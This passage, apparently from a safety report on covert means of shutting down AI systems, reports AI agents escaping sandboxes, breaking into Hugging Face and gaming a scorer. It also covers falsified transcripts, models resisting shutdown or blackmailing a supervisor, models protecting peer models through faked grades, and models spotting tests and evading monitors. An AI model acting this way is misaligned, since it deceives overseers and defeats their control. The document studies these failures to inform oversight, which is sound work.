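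The best lead on the seeds' origin came from Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee. He believed that a colleague's program had made them by scrambling a joke message, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Neither man could remember the exact wording, and they found no record of it. Solinas died in early 2023. Later that year, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for finding the original messages.

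In October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of the company's model Claude, without mentioning the joke. *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that the model had the answer in under thirty minutes. The seeds were the output of an ordinary random-number generator that took its starting value from the computer's clock, so there were no messages to find. In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) confirmed the result with his own version of the procedure. The clock readings run from May 1997 to April 1998. Anthropic's team donated the bounty to a non-profit organisation, which tripled its value to 36,864 dollars.

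The answer matters for the suspected backdoor because it limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. Cryptographers measure this freedom in *bits*, where *n* bits mean 2ⁿ possible choices. In 2017 Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described a way to steer the choice towards a hypothetical class of weak curves, which would have used 70 bits of freedom, or about a billion trillion choices. Valsorda calculated what a clock-based procedure would allow. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and he generously assumed that the agency could pick any of the first sixteen suitable curves that each second produced. That gives about a billion choices, or barely 30 bits:

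63,000,000 × 16 ≈ 1,000,000,000 ≈ 2³⁰

Bernstein and Lange's method would have needed roughly a trillion times as many. Valsorda concluded that the finding completely rules out their method, and that 30 bits are too few for any backdoor that only the NSA could use.

Anthropic was more cautious. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) quotes the company's judgement that a backdoor is now "much less plausible", and lists some remaining gaps. For instance, the procedure produces about twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published, and nobody has explained why the agency skipped the others. Knowing the origin of the seeds also does not show that the cryptography as a whole is sound. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.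 They did not name the affected systems.

### Hiding design secrets from capable models

The seed finding suggests that a capable model may be able to explain a design choice that was left unexplained. People had wondered about the seeds for a quarter of a century, and a cash prize had been on offer for three years. The model also avoided the false trail that had occupied human searchers, though this may be partly because its users left out the joke. If models generally avoid such false trails, a misleading explanation for a hidden feature might delay human investigators much more than it delays a model.

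The contrast between 25 years and half an hour is less impressive than it sounds. Few people had worked on the question full-time, and those who did mostly followed what Solinas remembered. Anthropic's staff also knew what they wanted explained and pointed the model at it, whereas an AI looking for a hidden shutdown measure would first have to suspect that one existed and decide where to look. A company has more reason to announce a success than a failed search, so one published success doesn't show how often a model would fail at similar tasks.

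Guesses were also unusually easy to check, because only a correct one reproduces the published seeds exactly. The model could therefore test ideas quickly and stop when one matched. In ordinary software, an odd piece of code may be a shutdown feature, a forgotten test or a mistake, and the model might have to run it to find out. There is also no sign that the NSA tried to disguise how it had made the seeds. They came from a programmer's routine choice, which an informed guess can recover. A model could not infer a secret that someone picked at random and kept off every computer.

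A shutdown measure could rely only partly on such a secret. A model may be unable to guess the password that activates a switch, but the switch has to be somewhere in the system, where the model could find, avoid or remove it without learning the password.

Other results make it less likely that the seed finding was a fluke. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic researchers had used a more advanced model to find improved attacks on two cryptographic designs. One attack seriously weakened HAWK, a newer signature scheme, and the other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected systems in use. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green considered the two results very different in quality. According to the December statement, the weaknesses that Anthropic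 and OpenAI later found are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed".

Nobody is known to have planted any of these flaws, but human experts had examined the designs and missed them. A hidden shutdown measure would need to escape the same kind of scrutiny. This evidence all comes from cryptography, though, where the designs are public and specialists have defined precisely what counts as breaking them. It is weaker evidence about a company's private software, which a model may see only in part.

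### How likely is discovery?

| Case | Time hidden | Who found it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| fast16 | About 21 years, with a copy publicly available for the last nine | Researchers at SentinelOne; Symantec then explained its purpose | Exposure long after most of its possible targets had gone; effect on the target unknown |
| Newag trains | Apparently years; the start is unclear | Dragon Sector, after repeated stoppages | Harm to Newag's reputation, and a lawsuit against the people who reported the locks |
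| Eaton kill switch | Up to about two years | Eaton, when the switch locked out its staff | Losses above 360,000 dollars and a four-year prison sentence |
| Nvidia chips | No hidden switch shown to exist | Chinese regulators raised the suspicion | A summons and a public denial; any lost sales unknown |
| Elliptic-curve seeds | About 29 years from their creation | Anthropic's staff, using Claude | A backdoor became much less plausible; users need to do nothing |

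No target in these cases is known to have found a planted measure before it first took effect. This gives limited support to the premise that a fallback can stay hidden until people need it, because an organisation that finds such a measure early may remove it without making the case public.

The risk of detection also grows with time. If a measure has an independent chance *h* of being discovered each year, its chance of staying secret for *n* years is (1 − *h*)ⁿ. With a 5 percent yearly risk, it has about a 60 percent chance of staying secret for ten years. With a 20 percent risk, it has about an 11 percent chance. These yearly risks are illustrative, since five cases are too few to estimate a real rate.

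The yearly risk of discovery would probably rise for a measure aimed at an AI. Fast16 lasted partly because few people had the skill and the motive to study an obscure old file, and a person who checks a file and finds nothing seldom returns to it. Each new model can examine the same software again, more thoroughly and at little cost, so a measure that one generation of models missed could be obvious to the next. Operators might use models to search for their own hidden measures first, but that would reveal them to at least one model.

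Outsiders could also expose the sabotage to the AI. Security researchers usually publish their findings so that others can protect themselves, as SentinelOne, Symantec and Dragon Sector did. If someone published a similar report about a switch hidden in an AI system, the AI could find the report through an ordinary web search.

Restricting knowledge of a measure to a few people reduces the chance of a leak, but the knowledge can be lost. Within a couple of decades, Solinas and his colleague could no longer say how they had made the seeds. Staff who inherited a secret shutdown measure might not know how to use it, or that it existed. Written instructions would solve that problem, but an AI with access to the company's files could find them.

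## What happened when OpenAI had to stop its own agents

In July 2026 OpenAI had to stop its own agents after agents in one of its internal tests broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This is the first case in this report that involved stopping an AI. OpenAI closed accounts, cut network connections and shut down the models. These measures worked, and none of them were covert, but OpenAI's staff took a long time to realise they were needed.

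The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can break into software through a particular weakness. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a piece of data called a *flag*. OpenAI ran the test in *sandboxes*, isolated computing environments that should have kept the agents away from the internet and from each other. It also switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. In its technical report, OpenAI names two models: the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release.

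OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they attribute about 95 percent of the agents in the attack to the research model.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
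|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for each other on an internal service that supplies software, then used it to reach the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed in late May |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | Staff looked into an alert and let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline and replaced it |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its security tests |
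| 8 July | Reached the internet again and found a new way to leave messages | |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked the agents out |
| 19 July | Gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | | OpenAI blocked the test, cut network access and connected the events to Hugging Face |
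| 23 July | | Staff reported that they had shut down all work using the research model's family |
| 29 July | | Staff found and stopped one more version |

### Noticing took longer than stopping

OpenAI had several chances to act before the agents reached Hugging Face. In late May, one team saw them using a message board and the internet, but its observation did not reach the people who led the response in early July. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to the right test. They found that agents were using the internal service to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals should have led it to respond sooner.

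The alert that finally led to action came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, and by the next day nobody could start new ones. By then the agents had been able to access the internet for eleven days. OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 17 July, a day after Hugging Face announced the intrusion, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected.

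In just five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert, and took over part of the test infrastructure. OpenAI does not report that they used those credentials against the monitoring, but agents trying to avoid shutdown would have had an obvious reason to do so.

Finding every copy took longer still. OpenAI owned the machines and was looking for the model, but it needed ten days after the alert to find the last running version, which staff stopped on 29 July. That version was a *checkpoint*, a saved state of a model's weights from some point in training. It handled little traffic, and nobody has linked it to any harm. A covert measure that has to reach every copy on its first use would need a better inventory of copies than OpenAI had.

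Hugging Face reacted faster, although it did not know whose agents they were or which model they used. The agents got in on a Saturday, and Hugging Face had locked them out by Monday. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the AI tools that sift its security alerts detected the attack first. When its staff then asked commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' commands, the models' safety filters blocked the requests, so the company had to run GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, on its own machines. An organisation that relies on a provider's AI in an emergency could be refused in the same way.

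A hidden switch would not have helped OpenAI in June or early July, because the people who could have pressed it didn't think there was an emergency. If they had, they could have used the ordinary controls.

### Removing one service did not end the behaviour

On 5 July OpenAI took the compromised service offline. Over that day and the next, it removed the shared login the agents had used and blocked their known ways in. A clean replacement erased the old messages. The security tests resumed on 7 July, and just after midnight UTC the agents were back on the internet. That afternoon they were exchanging messages by a new route.

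OpenAI was repairing a crashed service and restarted the tests itself, so the agents did not defeat a serious attempt to stop them. The episode is still a fair trial of a narrow kind of resource denial, where people take away the one resource they have seen an AI misuse. This denial delayed the agents by about three days, and the tests were not running for most of that time anyway.

The agents probably recovered so quickly partly because of their training. OpenAI notes that it had trained the agents that built the new message board while the earlier board and internet access were available. Staff later reviewed one of the training runs and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as it went on. Erasing the messages therefore left the tendency to send them in the model's weights.

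The agents also left material that other agents could use. An agent calling itself PHASEONE10841, which had started the main message board, sent a file of findings to a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The new agent went on to direct hundreds of others. On 19 July, agents running a different research model found keys and program code that earlier agents had left in the internal service, and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down every copy of the first model would not have prevented this. Someone who covertly disabled an AI would also have to find and remove its notes, which might describe what it had learned about the sabotage.

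The containment that began on 20 July was much broader. Staff disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. They blocked the test from running, cut the sandboxes' outside connections and permanently removed the software service from that environment. They also began rebuilding the compromised cluster from scratch. Over the next few days they locked away the weights of the model family and stopped all training and use of the research model and others derived from it.

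OpenAI could do all this in the open because it controlled the machines, the network and the weights. The agents had spread only to a limited extent beyond its systems. In its first public report, OpenAI (2026) lists four accounts on outside services that they had used, one for relaying traffic and another for storing data. The models ran on OpenAI's systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had also recently paused a different unreleased model that had escaped its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. Ordinary shutdown had not failed in either case, so the first premise for a covert fallback was not met.

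### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. Those that did were mostly stuck on their tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the board.

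Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI had at first thought that they broke in to steal solutions. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper about ExploitGym, and took it to mean that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Among 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60 mainly wanted to learn how to fool the scorer and about 30 were chiefly looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, though the two motives were often hard to separate. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's detailed account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

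OpenAI's scorer never made the check that the agents were worried about, so they could have submitted the flags they already had and passed. Instead, based on one paper, they spent days working against a hidden mechanism that did not exist. This is a bad sign for hidden shutdown measures, since it suggests that capable agents may look for one if they think it likely, even when they have seen no trace of it.

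No single agent could observe the scorer, because scoring began only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. So agents with little budget left volunteered to set up scripts that would report back to the board after their runs ended. Several attempts failed, but one revealed the beginning of the command that ran the scorer. A group of agents could study a shutdown measure in the same way, with some triggering it while the rest watched.

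The agents were less good at explaining what they saw. Their working environments occasionally reset without warning, and they began logging each reset to find out why. They blamed a shortage of memory until other agents reported resets when memory was not short. They then wrongly predicted when the next wave of resets would come. If some copies of an AI were suddenly stopped, the remaining copies might likewise misread the cause for a while.

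### Altered records, and the question of resistance

The agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues examined about 1,300 transcripts and found that roughly 7 percent contained faked results, in which the agent appeared to run one command while something else produced the output. All the cases they found were small trials. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in some kind of tampering, but by 13 July none seems to have managed to rewrite what was already in its transcript.

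When the agents gave a reason, it was to fool the automatic scorer. They often wrote about getting past automated security checks, but rarely about hiding from people. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the faked results in transcripts OpenAI supplied. Perhaps the company means the logs accurately recorded output that was already false. Either way, anyone relying on those transcripts to decide whether to shut the agents down would have read some false entries.

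Wijk and colleagues did not establish whether the agents resisted the people who stopped them. Their investigation covered events through 13 July and left out OpenAI's response. The closest evidence is about the agents that Hugging Face locked out. Some thought the service was overloaded or under maintenance and decided to wait. One told the board its access no longer worked. OpenAI's technical report does cover the response and describes no attempt by the agents to block the shutdown.

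Many agents accepted the end of their own runs if it helped the group. One had promised its remaining budget for an experiment but was reluctant to give it up, and another pressed it to keep its promise because the results would help hundreds of others. Agents like these may not fight for their own survival, but stopping them one at a time would not end their project.

Something close to a mass shutdown happened by chance at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents on the board, including those that coordinated the attack, stopped at once without warning. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended the runs. Activity against Hugging Face fell steeply, but other agents continued the campaign and gained administrator access to OpenAI's internal software service the next day.

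### How far the evidence carries

All of this happened in an internal test. In follow-up experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions it uses for its public products could cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A deployed model might therefore be less likely to start such an attack, but it would be harder to stop because people would be relying on it. OpenAI could shut down the research model without interrupting any customer's service, which must have made the decision easier.

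The agents were trying to get a good score, and staying switched on was useful to them only as a means to that goal. Their lack of visible resistance is therefore weak evidence of how a system with a stronger reason to keep running would behave. Controlled shutdown experiments test this more directly.

The investigators also had limited access. They spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could cover and could remove confidential information from their findings. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had already locked it away. METR took no payment but accepted around $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that some of their drafting decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future.

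The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Sol overlooked data and invented differences between datasets. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was studying, and once described a deceptive act without making the deception clear. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they can be checked against the board. The finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people is weaker because it depends on Sol having recognised deception.

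### What OpenAI plans to do next time

OpenAI's main change is to monitor the *chain of thought*, the text in which a model reasons before it acts, across many more of its tests and training runs. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Responders are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the whole company by type of task or agent, and to end them automatically if nobody answers a page. Fully automatic shutdown in severe cases remains its end goal. The company set these rules for itself, but American legislators have proposed legal requirements in the AI Kill Switch Act.

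If the rules had applied to the 19 July alert, staff should have paused the test by about 13:00 UTC, before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43. The rules might have made an even bigger difference on 27 June, when the staff on call knew the activity was real but judged it harmless enough to continue. The new rule tells staff to pause unless the alert is false.

OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so they may do less well on new kinds of behaviour. The agents also wrote unusually openly about deceiving the scorer and did not seem to expect it to read their reasoning. Agents that learned that people read their reasoning might write less down, which would give the monitors less to detect.

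Most of the plan is an open emergency stop, since OpenAI has published the rules and the agents may well read them. One part relies on concealment. OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires", which are meant to expose agents that go where they should not. Like the baited tests that Bostrom described, they help with noticing a problem, which is where OpenAI had the most difficulty in July. But alerts are useful only while the monitoring works, and in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring during routine work.

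## Experiments: how models respond to shutdown and whether they notice tests

OpenAI describes no attempt by its agents to resist shutdown, but nobody had set out to test whether they would. Other researchers have tested this with different models. They give a model a task, let it learn that someone is about to switch something off, and record what it does.

Some models interfered with shutdown, and there are at least four possible explanations. The model may have a drive to keep running. It may be pursuing its task and treating the shutdown as an obstacle. It may have received conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one. Or it may be acting out the role that an obviously contrived scenario seems to call for. A model with a drive to keep running would always have a reason to look for hidden off-switches. If the only cause is confusing instructions, clearer wording would fix the problem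 without a hidden off-switch.

### A shutdown in the middle of a maths test

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, treats it as the most comprehensive assessment of shutdown resistance so far. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen models to work through a list of maths problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, they told the model that requesting the next problem would run a script to switch it off. They counted a run as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

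Thorstad finds this unsurprising, because the models had been told to finish a task and nothing indicated that the shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. Changing the wording of the prompt produced more informative results. When a prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 percent in GPT-5 and 2 percent in o3, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when the prompt added that it should comply even if this interfered with its task, and to 2 percent when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over all others.

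Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then tried two further additions on three leading models. In one, they explained that the model could comply just by requesting the next problem. In the other, they explained that the operators were shutting the model down to wipe it and replace it with a more capable one. According to Thorstad, each addition eliminated the resistance.

Explaining the reason for the shutdown was enough to stop these models from resisting. This is evidence against a drive to keep running, because a model that valued its survival should have resisted more on learning that it was about to be erased. The results better fit a conflict between instructions, with Grok 4 giving unusual weight to the task, though they also fit a weak drive that a firm order can override. In either case, people could not use an explanation to prevent resistance to a covert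 shutdown, because it would reveal what they were trying to hide.

Thorstad warns against reading too much into the experiment, because it covers one task in which nothing harmful was at stake and most of the resistance came from Grok 4, which already had a poor reputation for safety. He suggests that the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. That seems too generous, since o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs unless they were told not to, and the people who write a deployed model's instructions may not think to mention shutdown. The three models are also from 2025 and several versions behind the current ones, so their exact rates of resistance are weak evidence about the systems that a fallback would have to stop.

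### Blackmail over a planned shutdown

Anthropic's experiments gave models leverage over the people in charge. In one, which Thorstad recounts, Claude 4 could infer from a set of fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 pm and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic's study of "agentic misalignment" (2025) tested 16 models that could send emails and read sensitive data on their own. *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that models from several developers sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked confidential information to competitors, even when their instructions forbade it. Anthropic said it had not seen Claude do this in actual use.

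Confusing instructions are a poor explanation for behaviour that the instructions ruled out, and role-play is a better one. The emails contained a deadline, a guilty secret and the one person the secret could hurt, which is a familiar setup for blackmail in thrillers. Thorstad notes that the researchers on both projects acknowledge the limits of such tests.

Role-play is little comfort as an explanation for bad behaviour in tests, because a model can also treat a real situation as role-play. In July 2026, during a test of hacking ability at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its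 targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and they recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation simulated.

The blackmail scene is relevant to the premise that a failed attempt should not leave people worse off. Claude 4 learned of the shutdown from ordinary correspondence while it still had time to act. Switching it off without warning would have left it no time to make a threat, which is an argument for secrecy. But several people usually have to arrange a shutdown, and they write to each other. A system that reads their messages gets the same warning Claude 4 did, and perhaps better material for a threat.

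No one knows how often deployed models would resist shutdown. Rogelberg cites a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, which examined 180,000 transcripts of people using AI systems between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 cases in which a system acted against its user's intentions or did something deceptive or covert. That is about one per 260 transcripts, but the count covers all kinds of disobedience and deception, so it does not give a rate for resisting shutdown.

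### Protecting another model

A model may also interfere with the shutdown of another model. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model received an office task that, if done honestly, would lead to the shutdown or deletion of another AI, its "peer". In some versions, the model had to grade the peer's work, which the researchers had designed to fail. In others, it had to clear a server that held the peer's weights. The model also learned how well the two had worked together, summarized as a trust score of 9.5, 5.2 or 2.1 out of 10.

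All eight models sometimes protected the peer. They falsified grades, interfered with shutdown settings, moved weights to safety, or followed the rules only when they appeared to be observed. The highest rate of protection was 99 percent, for a cooperative peer, but models protected uncooperative peers too. They also resisted their own shutdown more when a peer was present.

Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the prompt did not mention preservation (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). The goal of finishing the task cannot explain the behaviour either, because protecting the peer model meant doing the task wrong.

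A replication published on the forum LessWrong, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with five of the models. In most scenarios, models again protected a peer more if they had worked well with it, but the size of the effect was less consistent. Rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original, while those for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. Some of the variation is due to chance. The replication's text reports 50 runs for each combination of model, scenario and relationship (its table of settings lists 100), and with 50 runs, a true rate of 50 percent will usually produce a result between 36 and 64 percent. Chance probably doesn't explain the difference for Gemini, because when Potter and colleagues reran that model with their own set-up unchanged, they no longer got their published figures. Google may have altered the model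 in the meantime.

The most useful variation replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would lose their job over a low grade. Across four models, the replication found no significant difference in how often they protected the human and the AI. This makes loyalty among AIs an unlikely explanation, although Potter and colleagues had raised "AI solidarity" as a possibility, according to Rogelberg. A general reluctance to harm a colleague fits better. The Duke University post *I'm sorry Hal, I can't say that* (2026) suggests that this reluctance may come from human instincts about loyalty and survival that models absorbed from their training text, or from safety training against causing harm that models also apply to deleting software.

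The models' written reasoning also makes it unlikely that they misunderstood their instructions. In 99 percent of the runs where the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, its reasoning mentioned the conflict with its instructions and justified going ahead. An older model, GPT-4.1-mini, classified the reasoning, so the exact figure depends on that model's classifications.

This matters for any plan to use one AI to shut down another. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), companies typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another. If a fallback depends on a monitoring model to report trouble, that model might understate the trouble. Some Claude models openly refused the task because they considered the peer's shutdown unethical. An open refusal would delay a shutdown, but operators would know about it, unlike a falsified grade.

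Further training may change the form of the behaviour more than the amount. The replication followed one small model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training. The rates of the four kinds of misbehaviour totalled 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 percentage points. The rate of moving weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 points, while the rate of behaving well only under observation rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A single small model is weak evidence, but a developer who had tested only for moved weights would have thought the problem was largely solved.

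In the Qwen3.5 family, larger models generally protected their peers less than smaller ones did. One explanation given in the replication is that larger models are better at recognising tests. If so, some of their good behaviour may disappear in ordinary use.

### Recognising a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition or suspicion that someone is testing it. The model may write this down, or only its internal activity may show it. Evaluation awareness has become common enough to cast doubt on safety tests of all kinds. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report for AISI, finds that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than AISI expected.

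Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, considered whether it might be under evaluation in 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Anthropic's own figure for the model is 43 percent, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5.

AISI's figure shows how often the thought of being tested came up, while Anthropic's shows how often it appeared to make a difference. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) explains that Anthropic used an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, and Anthropic counted those that scored 6 or more, meaning that the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a real choice. cheema objects that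 Anthropic hardly says what difference it made. A model that suspects a test might behave better than usual, or it might take more risks because it thinks nothing is real.

One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two recent Claude models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. One version of the task opened with a line saying that it belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it. The earlier Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. peralice spent only a couple of days on the experiment and calls it very tentative. It also covers a single artificial task, and Fable 5.2 still exploited flaws in an ordinary benchmark problem.

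If the effect is general, a low rate of shutdown resistance in a new model would be hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar case, in which Anthropic and AISI both found newer models less aggressive than Mythos 5 but disagree about whether the cause was better training or the models recognising the test.

Rehearsals of a fallback would have the same weakness. Suppose a company stages a sudden loss of computing power to see whether its AI would accept one, and the AI does not resist. If the AI had recognised the rehearsal, the company would learn very little about how it would behave in a real emergency.

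### Suspecting a test is not finding a switch

A model that considers the possibility of a test 96 percent of the time might seem able to see through almost any concealment. But a test has only one secret, which is that it is a test, and a model can guess that without any special insight. Before release, most of what it encounters is a test of some kind. How much a suspicion is worth depends on how often the model has the same suspicion in real work:

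odds of a test, given suspicion = prior odds × (share of tests that arouse suspicion ÷ share of real tasks that arouse suspicion)

AISI's 96 percent can't show how well the model tells tests from real work without a matching figure for how often real tasks arouse suspicion. If 80 percent of real tasks did, the ratio of the two rates would be 96 ÷ 80, or 1.2, and suspicion would be almost worthless as a sign of a test. If only 8 percent did, the ratio would be 12, and the model would be very good at telling the two apart. The 96 percent also counts runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test, which is weaker than concluding that it was.

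To find a hidden shutdown measure, a model would have to pick out one feature among the many in a computing system and work out what it does. None of the experiments above required a model to do this, and even the search for the elliptic-curve seeds began after a person pointed out the puzzle.

Even if a model never finds a hidden measure, suspicion could weaken the measure by leading the model to take general precautions, as OpenAI's agents did against a scoring check they had imagined. Suspicion could instead help the shutdown, because a model that mistakes a real shutdown for a test might cooperate in order to pass. Relying on this would be unsafe, since Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were simulated.

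A model's written reasoning is one of the few places where people could check whether it has discovered the sabotage, but it is becoming less reliable as a source. AISI measured how hard a maths problem models could solve without writing down any working. Earlier models solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 6 minutes at most, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved one that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网. Such a model could also work out the purpose of a suspicious feature without leaving a written trace. Tools that read internal states, like those Anthropic used, might still reveal it.

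### What models can report about their own training

A developer could hide a measure inside the model itself by training it to stop working when it receives a certain input and behave normally otherwise. Because the measure would be stored in the model's weights, the model might be able to report it.

Models have some knowledge of how they would behave. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same data could, so it was probably drawing on something besides that data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. However, these models were specially trained to predict themselves, and Binder and colleagues leave open how far the ability extends to more complex situations.

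In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues skipped that special training and trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as taking large financial risks or writing insecure code, without describing it. The models could then describe the behaviour themselves. Some models had learned to behave in a certain way only when a trigger was present. These models could sometimes tell that they had such a conditional behaviour, even when the trigger was absent, but by default they could not say what the trigger was.

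This is partly encouraging for a trained-in shutdown measure, because a model that cannot name the trigger cannot easily watch for it. But a covert measure depends on the model not knowing about it, and a model that knows *some* trigger exists can start to take general precautions. A result that holds only sometimes is also a weak basis for a plan that must work the first time, and the models in both studies are much less capable than current ones. A model would have to investigate to find a switch in a chip or in the surrounding software, because training never put that switch into its weights.

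### Whether to ask first

The maths test and the blackmail scene give conflicting evidence on whether to keep a shutdown secret from the model. In the maths test, a model stopped resisting when told clearly how and why to shut down. In the blackmail scene, knowing about the shutdown gave the model time to make a threat.

Operators who cannot tell whether a system is resisting shutdown or following a badly worded instruction could find out by giving it one clear order to stop. If the wording was the problem, the order will probably work, and they will not need their hidden measure. If the system is resisting, it will learn from the order that people want it off, and the hidden measure will lose much of its surprise. Using the measure without warning preserves the surprise, but it risks the harm a failed attempt could do when the system might have stopped if told.

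On present evidence, asking the AI to shut down before trying sabotage looks like the better choice, because clear orders worked in nearly every run of the maths test. But the models in that test had little at stake and no way to retaliate. The evidence would be much weaker for a system that had already ignored one clear order, and by then the operators would have lost some of the element of surprise.

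## Experiments: can inputs make a capable model fail on demand?

An AI that ignores a clear order to stop still reads its inputs, and one of them might make it fail. People could use such an adversarial input without controlling the machines the AI runs on, so it might reach copies on strangers' computers that no hidden switch could affect. But it would have to work on a system that may be more capable than the people trying to stop it. The clearest evidence on whether that is possible comes from the board game Go.

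### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround territory and capture the other's stones. The best programs are far better than the best humans. Researchers can measure a program's strength by its results against other strong players, and its *robustness* by training an opponent solely to beat it.

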